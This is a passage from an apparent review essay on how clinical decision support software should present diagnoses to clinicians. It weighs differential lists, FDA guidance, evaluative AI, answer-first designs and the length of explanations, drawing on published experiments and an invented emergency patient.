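| Other causes | 13% | 60% | Not shown |

The extra line shows the clinician that the answer is probably not on the list. If it is left out, the shortened list has the same percentages in the last column as it had before any test. All three diseases became less likely by the same factor, so their shares of 100% did not change. A clinician who relied on that display could keep treating pneumonia despite strong evidence against it.

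The line is useful only if its probability is realistic. Developers can check this on past patients by counting how often the confirmed diagnosis was missing from the list. For models that produce whole differentials, such as those in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), this count matters as much as the accuracy of the top answer. Developers should report it with the length of the list, since a model can miss fewer diagnoses by naming more.

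We still need an experiment that measures how much a list lowers clinicians' accuracy when it omits the correct diagnosis. Researchers could give some clinicians such a list and others no list, then compare how many in each group find the correct diagnosis.

### Charts, examples and written reasons

How a system presents possible diagnoses can affect people's opinion of it. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, ran two experiments in which undergraduates played patients with a bowel complaint. Over six simulated weeks, an imaginary system called MediBot first gave a likely but wrong diagnosis and later changed it to the correct one, coeliac disease.

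In the first experiment, 80 students received no explanation, a general introduction to how MediBot worked, or an explanation of each decision. The explanations of each decision included a short text and a bar chart of how likely each disease was. They raised ratings of satisfaction and accuracy mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The introduction didn't have this effect, even though it warned students that the first diagnosis might be wrong, but it did improve their understanding of MediBot's method by the end.

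The second experiment separated the text from the charts by dividing 113 students into four groups. One group got no explanation, one read only written reasons, one read the same reasons with charts, and one read them with examples of past patients. During the weeks when MediBot's diagnosis was wrong, students who saw charts or examples were more satisfied than the other two groups and thought MediBot was more accurate. Written reasons alone were no better than no explanation. By the end, once MediBot had found the right diagnosis, the groups no longer differed.

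The charts showed both the overall likelihoods and how strongly each symptom pointed to each disease, so we can't attribute the charts' effect to the likelihoods alone. Examples worked about as well as the charts. But a chart of likelihoods may have an advantage over prose, because if coeliac disease is already on the chart with a low bar, a later change to that diagnosis looks like an update rather than a mistake.

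For clinicians, the higher satisfaction is a mixed result. The charts and examples made students more satisfied with a system while it was wrong. Its diagnosis was reasonable given the information it had, so students would have been mistaken to lose all trust in it. But a prudent user should also have wondered whether to test for coeliac disease earlier. The experiments measured only ratings. Radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues did benefit from written reasons, which shows that student satisfaction is a poor predictor of physician accuracy.

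### How US law treats a list and a single answer

American law gives developers a reason to show a list. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
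3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring an explanation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the software also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data, such as an empty field for the leg scan. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

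Whether software meets the third criterion depends partly on how many diagnoses it offers. The table compares the 2026 guidance with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) for software that meets the other criteria, except where noted.

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses, ranked or not | Not a device | Not a device |
| One diagnosis | A device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate |
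| Risk score for one disease | A device | Same exception in some cases, such as future heart disease, but not for a risk within 24 hours |
| Advice for a critical, urgent decision | A device | A device, because there is too little time to review the basis |

In 2022, the FDA justified the distinction by citing automation bias, and its reasoning is plausible. A clinician who sees only "pneumonia" has to think of embolism unaided. But a list can satisfy the third criterion and still omit embolism, or contain three versions of the same infection. The quality of the entries matters more to the patient than their number, which is easy for a regulator to check.

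The 2026 exception leaves developers unsure whether they can rely on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain how to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". DLA Piper (2026) adds that the agency can withdraw the exception for a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary.

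The FDA's condition for showing one diagnosis alone is that the alternatives are "highly improbable". A 12% risk of embolism clearly isn't, so the invented patient's screen would need to show more than "pneumonia". But developers may well use the model's own estimates to decide what is improbable. If the model wrongly put this patient's risk of embolism at 0.5% and underestimated the other alternatives too, the software could show pneumonia alone, and the clinician wouldn't see a list that might have exposed the error.

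## When to show the system's diagnosis, and with how much explanation

Even a complete list of possible causes can reach the clinician at the wrong moment. If clinicians read it before they examine the patient, the top entry may anchor them. If they read it afterwards, they may already have stopped looking for other explanations. Designers can choose between three arrangements:

- System first: the clinician sees the system's diagnosis, usually with an explanation, and accepts or rejects it.
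- Clinician first: the clinician records a diagnosis, then sees the system's and can revise their own.
- Evidence only: the screen shows findings for and against the possible diagnoses but doesn't recommend one.

For the invented patient, the software could show "possible embolism" on arrival or only after the doctor has entered "pneumonia". It could also list the evidence for and against each disease and leave the conclusion to the doctor.

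### The argument for evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for showing evidence without a recommendation and calls this approach evaluative AI. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never tells you the answer. The argument for building software like Prudence has three premises and a conclusion:

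1. Recommendations take control away from the decision-maker, who can't choose which options to get feedback on.
2. Explanations defend the recommendation. Even a contrastive explanation only gives reasons why the alternative is wrong.
3. People make decisions by testing hypotheses. They notice something that needs explaining, think of possible causes, judge each one against the evidence and settle on the best, at least for now. An explanation of the software's output helps with a different task, which is working out why the software produced it.
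4. Software should therefore help people narrow down the options, and give evidence for and against any option they want to consider.

Miller illustrates this with a mock-up for skin lesions. The software removes the unlikely diagnoses from a list of seven, which leaves three. The clinician then selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour and position support it while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

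The proposal is meant for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. A suspected embolism has high stakes, but emergency doctors see breathless patients every day and often have to decide quickly.

### Do the premises hold?

The evidence that recommendations take control away is mixed. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but the names alone made the question leading. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19 emergency physicians and surgeons at an American children's hospital about software for treating severe injuries, and 17 wanted it to recommend interventions. One physician said in an interview that a "medium risk" label would leave them wondering whether the software recommended treatment.

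Physicians wanted to be free to overrule the software, but some worried about the legal consequences if the patient's record showed that they had. So part of the pressure to comply comes from legal worries rather than from what the software displays, and a hospital could reduce that part with clear rules about who is responsible for the decision.

The second premise is true of most heat maps, citations and written rationales, but software can recommend a diagnosis and also list the findings against it. The premise is therefore a good reason to add contrary evidence, but not a reason to remove the recommendation.

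The third premise describes good decision-makers better than decision-makers in general. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Research on deliberate reflection also suggests that checking a first diagnosis can help, at least in difficult cases.

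Many clinicians don't consider several hypotheses unprompted. In an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians listened to descriptions of injured children and decided on treatment. In about half of the decisions, they chose an answer after hearing the first vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. They later changed their answer in only 11% of decisions. Software that gives evidence only about the hypotheses a clinician selects won't help a clinician who has stopped considering others.

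Even if all three premises are true, hiding the recommendation may achieve less than it seems to. A clinician who sees how common each disease is and the weight of every finding for every diagnosis can add up the figures to find which diagnosis the system ranks first. The shortlist is also a kind of recommendation. If the skin-lesion software wrongly removes melanoma from the list, it may mislead the clinician as badly as a wrong diagnosis would.

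### Evidence without a recommendation

Le and colleagues compared evaluative AI with two alternatives in their house-price experiment. They recruited 302 people online, who judged 12 houses from six features each. The model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six.

| Measure | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
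| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the prediction accounts for almost all of the drop in agreement with wrong predictions, from 73.9% to 54.2%, but it also made people disagree with far more of the correct predictions. Adding evidence about the other two prices undid most of that harm. The reasons that 95 new participants wrote in a second experiment help explain this. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence and judged from the house's features, probably because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

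The overall improvement was small. The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who always gave their answer a 50% chance of being right would score 0.25, slightly better than the best group's average.

Whether showing evidence without a recommendation reduces errors also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with people who saw the prediction, those who saw evidence for every price agreed with about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions but rejected about seven more of every 100 right ones. If these rates held for a system that was right seven times in eight, as CORA was on the dermatology questions, people would accept 21 fewer wrong suggestions and reject 46 more right ones in 800 cases. The two effects would balance if the model were right about 76% of the time.

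That calculation is rough, because people may behave differently once they know how accurate a system is. It also counts all errors as equally harmful. But it suggests that the case for hiding recommendations gets weaker as systems become more accurate.

People can also rely too much on the evidence itself, even when the model's conclusion is hidden. For one house, all the model's evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone followed the evidence and chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

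The participants were lay people judging house prices, with a £2 bonus for getting at least nine answers right. Miller warns against drawing conclusions about experts from low-stakes experiments with lay people, and that warning applies here. A clinician who knows what embolism looks like might be better at spotting misleading evidence, or might pay less attention to the evidence in general.

### Recommendations in the trauma room

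Mastrianni and colleagues compared similar arrangements in an experiment with 35 clinicians (surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers) from six American health systems. The accuracy results include 34 of them. Each clinician listened to 12 recorded cases, based on real injured children, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recordings lasted about a minute and a half, and clinicians had to answer within 30 seconds of the end.

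For three cases, clinicians had no AI support. For another three, a screen summarised the patient's findings as they came up in the recording and highlighted abnormal ones. For the other six, the screen showed the same summary and, at the end, a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
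|---|---|
| Summary against no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation against no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

Only the second comparison was statistically significant. Neither display slowed clinicians. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a recommendation conflicting with the clinician's first answer challenged it in a way the summary did not.

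The timing of the answers makes this explanation less convincing. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Among final answers chosen while the recording was still playing, 64% were right with the fuller display and 55% with the summary alone, although the two displays looked the same at that point. The 64% is inflated because it excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected. But only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, too few to explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may therefore be due to chance.

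Rough correction and holding rates can also be calculated from the published counts for trauma clinicians who were still on the case when the recommendation appeared. When they had chosen a wrong answer and the recommendation was right, they corrected 15 of 66 answers (23%). When they had chosen a right answer and the recommendation was wrong, they kept 29 of 31 (94%). The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered before seeing its advice, but both their rates were about 64%, so answering first doesn't determine how much clinicians rely on a system. The trauma clinicians had only seconds to reconsider and got no cited passages, and 12 of the 35 said they ignored the recommendations.

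The experiment only partly tests evaluative AI, because the summary did not organise the findings into evidence for and against each option, and the decisions concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. The experiment does suggest that highlighting abnormal findings is not enough to produce a large improvement under time pressure.

### Making clinicians answer first

Asking users for their answer before showing them the system's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before settling on an answer. Le and colleagues list four versions from earlier research. The system's advice can appear only when the user requests it, only after the user has answered, or after a 30-second wait, or the user can see only the explanation and never the advice.

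In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which Miller summarises, cognitive forcing made people slightly less likely to accept wrong advice but did not significantly improve their performance. Participants also liked the cognitive forcing designs least.

Answering first probably brings no improvement because people become more attached to their own answer, whether or not it is right. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which delaying the advice made people less likely to accept it, regardless of its accuracy. According to Le and colleagues, radiologists who answered first were less likely to use the AI's advice even though it was more accurate than they were. For the invented patient, a doctor who has just typed "pneumonia" may be less easily misled by a false embolism flag, but also harder to convince when there really is a clot.

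The best comparison of the two orders with clinicians is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 clinicians used a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Some clinicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

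Diagnostic accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% with conventional resources, according to a summary of the trial by Everett and colleagues. Both orders helped, but a three-point difference in a trial of this size is weak evidence for preferring either. The synthesis may also have reduced any effect of the order, because it made clinicians in both groups compare the two opinions. As with CORA, average accuracy doesn't show how often clinicians gave up a right answer.

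Bokov and colleagues note that clinicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. If so, they may have lost about as much by rejecting the AI's right answers as they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

Having clinicians answer first also takes time. Suppose entering a first diagnosis takes 30 seconds in the invented emergency department. Asking only about the 225 flagged patients in every 1,000 would take less than two hours, but clinicians could then tell from the request that the system had flagged the patient before they gave their own diagnosis. To avoid this, the department would have to ask about all 1,000 patients, which would take more than eight hours.

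The delay matters most in emergencies. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. Those participants weren't experts, so the finding may not apply to emergency physicians, who are trained to make quick decisions.

Making their own assessment first can still help clinicians judge an unfamiliar system. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the development of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. To protect the infants, the three clinicians who tested it saw its estimate only after deciding on further treatment. They came to trust the software once they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they found a simple graph of the predictions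 more useful than technical explanations of the model.

But the study covered only nine infants, and about one in ten infants in this screening programme has cerebral palsy. The clinicians probably saw one or two affected infants at most, so they had little chance to learn how the software performs on infants who have the condition. Nine comparisons are too few to show whether their trust was justified.

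### Fuller and shorter explanations

In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) compared fuller and shorter explanations of a diagnosis. Primary-care clinicians diagnosed invented patients with balance problems, with the help of diagnoses that appeared to come from software. The researchers had written these diagnoses and made half of them wrong. Four clinicians saw all the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind each diagnosis, while three others saw only the examination results. The counts below are totals of the paper's results for each participant.

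| Decision | Fuller explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 1 of 13 (8%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Made the right decision overall | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Bussone and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations encouraged clinicians to rely too much on the system, while shorter ones encouraged them to rely too much on themselves. Participants' comments support this. One participant who saw the fuller version accepted a diagnosis because the system seemed to know more than they did.

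But the difference in over-reliance depends on very few people. Three of the seven clinicians accepted every diagnosis they saw, two with the fuller explanation and one with the shorter. Among the other four, those with the fuller explanation accepted four of eight wrong diagnoses and those with the shorter one accepted three of eight. The study is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but not good evidence that fuller explanations cause over-reliance.

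The two versions differed in content as well as length. The shorter one left out the patient's history and symptoms, and clinicians concluded that the software had not used this information. One said this lowered their confidence because they normally focus on the history. A short explanation that included the most important part of the history might have been more convincing than the long one.

The clinicians also saw a percentage for the system's certainty, which had little effect on whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses with a certainty above 75% and 18 of 26 with a certainty below 30%. Comments from four of the seven clinicians showed that they didn't understand the percentage. Some wondered how likely the alternatives were, which a list of diagnoses with probabilities would have shown.

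Larger studies also suggest that more explanation makes people more willing to accept advice. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, a rationale of about 190 words helped radiologists mainly when GPT-4 was right. If this is typical, longer explanations are most useful with an accurate system whose advice clinicians tend to reject, and riskiest with a system that is often wrong.

Too much detail can also make a screen harder to use. Sporsem and colleagues cite a survey by Chazette and Schneider in which people expected explanations to improve their understanding but worried about information overload and complicated screens. Showing details only on request would keep the screen simpler, but clinicians who feel sure of a diagnosis are the least likely to request them, and they are the ones who most need to see a finding that contradicts it.

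It therefore seems sensible to keep contrary findings and dangerous alternatives visible and to put most of the supporting detail behind a click. Many systems instead show a heat map or citation automatically and show no evidence against the diagnosis. None of the experiments described here tested the two layouts against each other with clinicians.

### Junior and senior clinicians

Junior clinicians might need a different arrangement from senior ones. Miller expects that when a system gives no reasons, experts will trust their own knowledge and novices will rely too much on the system. If that is right, having clinicians give their own diagnosis before they see the system's would protect juniors from wrong advice but could make seniors even less willing to accept good advice.

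Some remarks in the trauma study are consistent with this. A surgical resident expected junior doctors to be more afraid of contradicting the software, because they would assume it had learned from the best standard of care. Another resident thought ignoring a recommendation would be hard but possible, since doctors are used to disagreeing with test results.

These studies don't establish whether clinicians' expertise changes how they respond to an AI's recommendations. In the trauma study, being in training was not associated with accuracy, but the reported analysis did not test whether trainees responded differently to the recommendations. Critical-care physicians were more accurate than emergency physicians, but that comparison included only four critical-care physicians. In Bussone and colleagues' study, no participants had specialist knowledge of balance disorders, so it can't show how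 specialists would have responded.

Seniority may also be too crude a category. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* describes research in which AI help affected radiologists differently. A hospital could measure each clinician's correction and holding rates, but this would take many cases with known outcomes. The holding rate would be especially slow to measure because a good system rarely gives wrong advice. Until a hospital has these rates, it seems better to give everyone the same screen and let them open as much detail as they want.

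### One screen for the invented patient

The table shows one possible order for the invented patient's screen.

| Step | What the clinician sees | Reason for its place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's findings, each marked "found", "looked for and not found" or "not recorded" | The clinician can form a first impression from the facts and notice gaps | Inferred |
| 2 | "What is your leading diagnosis?" | A recorded answer makes it harder to adopt the system's diagnosis without thinking | Tested, mostly with lay people; it can also make clinicians reject good advice |
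| 3 | Pneumonia 50%, heart failure 25%, embolism 12% (dangerous to miss), other causes 13% | The clinician sees alternatives before ordering tests | Early suggestions tested with GPs; the warning and the line for other causes are inferred |
| 4 | Evidence for and against each disease, with its weight and how common the disease is | The clinician can check the estimates and look for errors | Evidence for every option tested with lay people; inferred for clinicians |
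| 5 | "Consider a scan of the lung arteries: 12% is above the testing threshold" | The advice comes after the evidence, so the clinician can judge it | A recommendation after a summary tested in trauma care; inferred for diagnosis |
| 6 | On request: similar past patients, guideline passages and heat maps | Supporting detail can persuade clinicians even when the diagnosis is wrong | Persuasive effect partly tested; placing it behind a click is inferred |

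For embolism, the fourth step would show that the yellow sputum and clear leg veins count against the diagnosis almost as strongly as the recent operation and the earlier clot count for it, and that the resulting 12% probability still justifies a scan. Past results for similar estimates should appear next to the 12%.

The second and third steps conflict, because early suggestions made GPs more accurate but asking for an answer first delays the suggestions. The compromise is to ask for a single diagnosis as soon as the initial findings are available, then show the list immediately. The clinician would still see embolism before deciding which tests to order. No one has tested whether this keeps the benefits of both arrangements.

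The screen should also not show a simple message of agreement. If the doctor enters "pneumonia" and the system also ranks it first, a message such as "The system agrees" could end the search for other causes, even when the patient still needs a test for embolism. The comparison should therefore cover every disease whose probability is above its testing threshold, not only the first on each list.

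For some patients, waiting for the doctor's first answer would be too dangerous. If the estimated risk of embolism is above 50%, the software could alert the doctor immediately. The doctor would lose the chance to form an independent opinion, but when about three in four of the alerts are right, a delay could do more harm than anchoring the doctor to the software's diagnosis.
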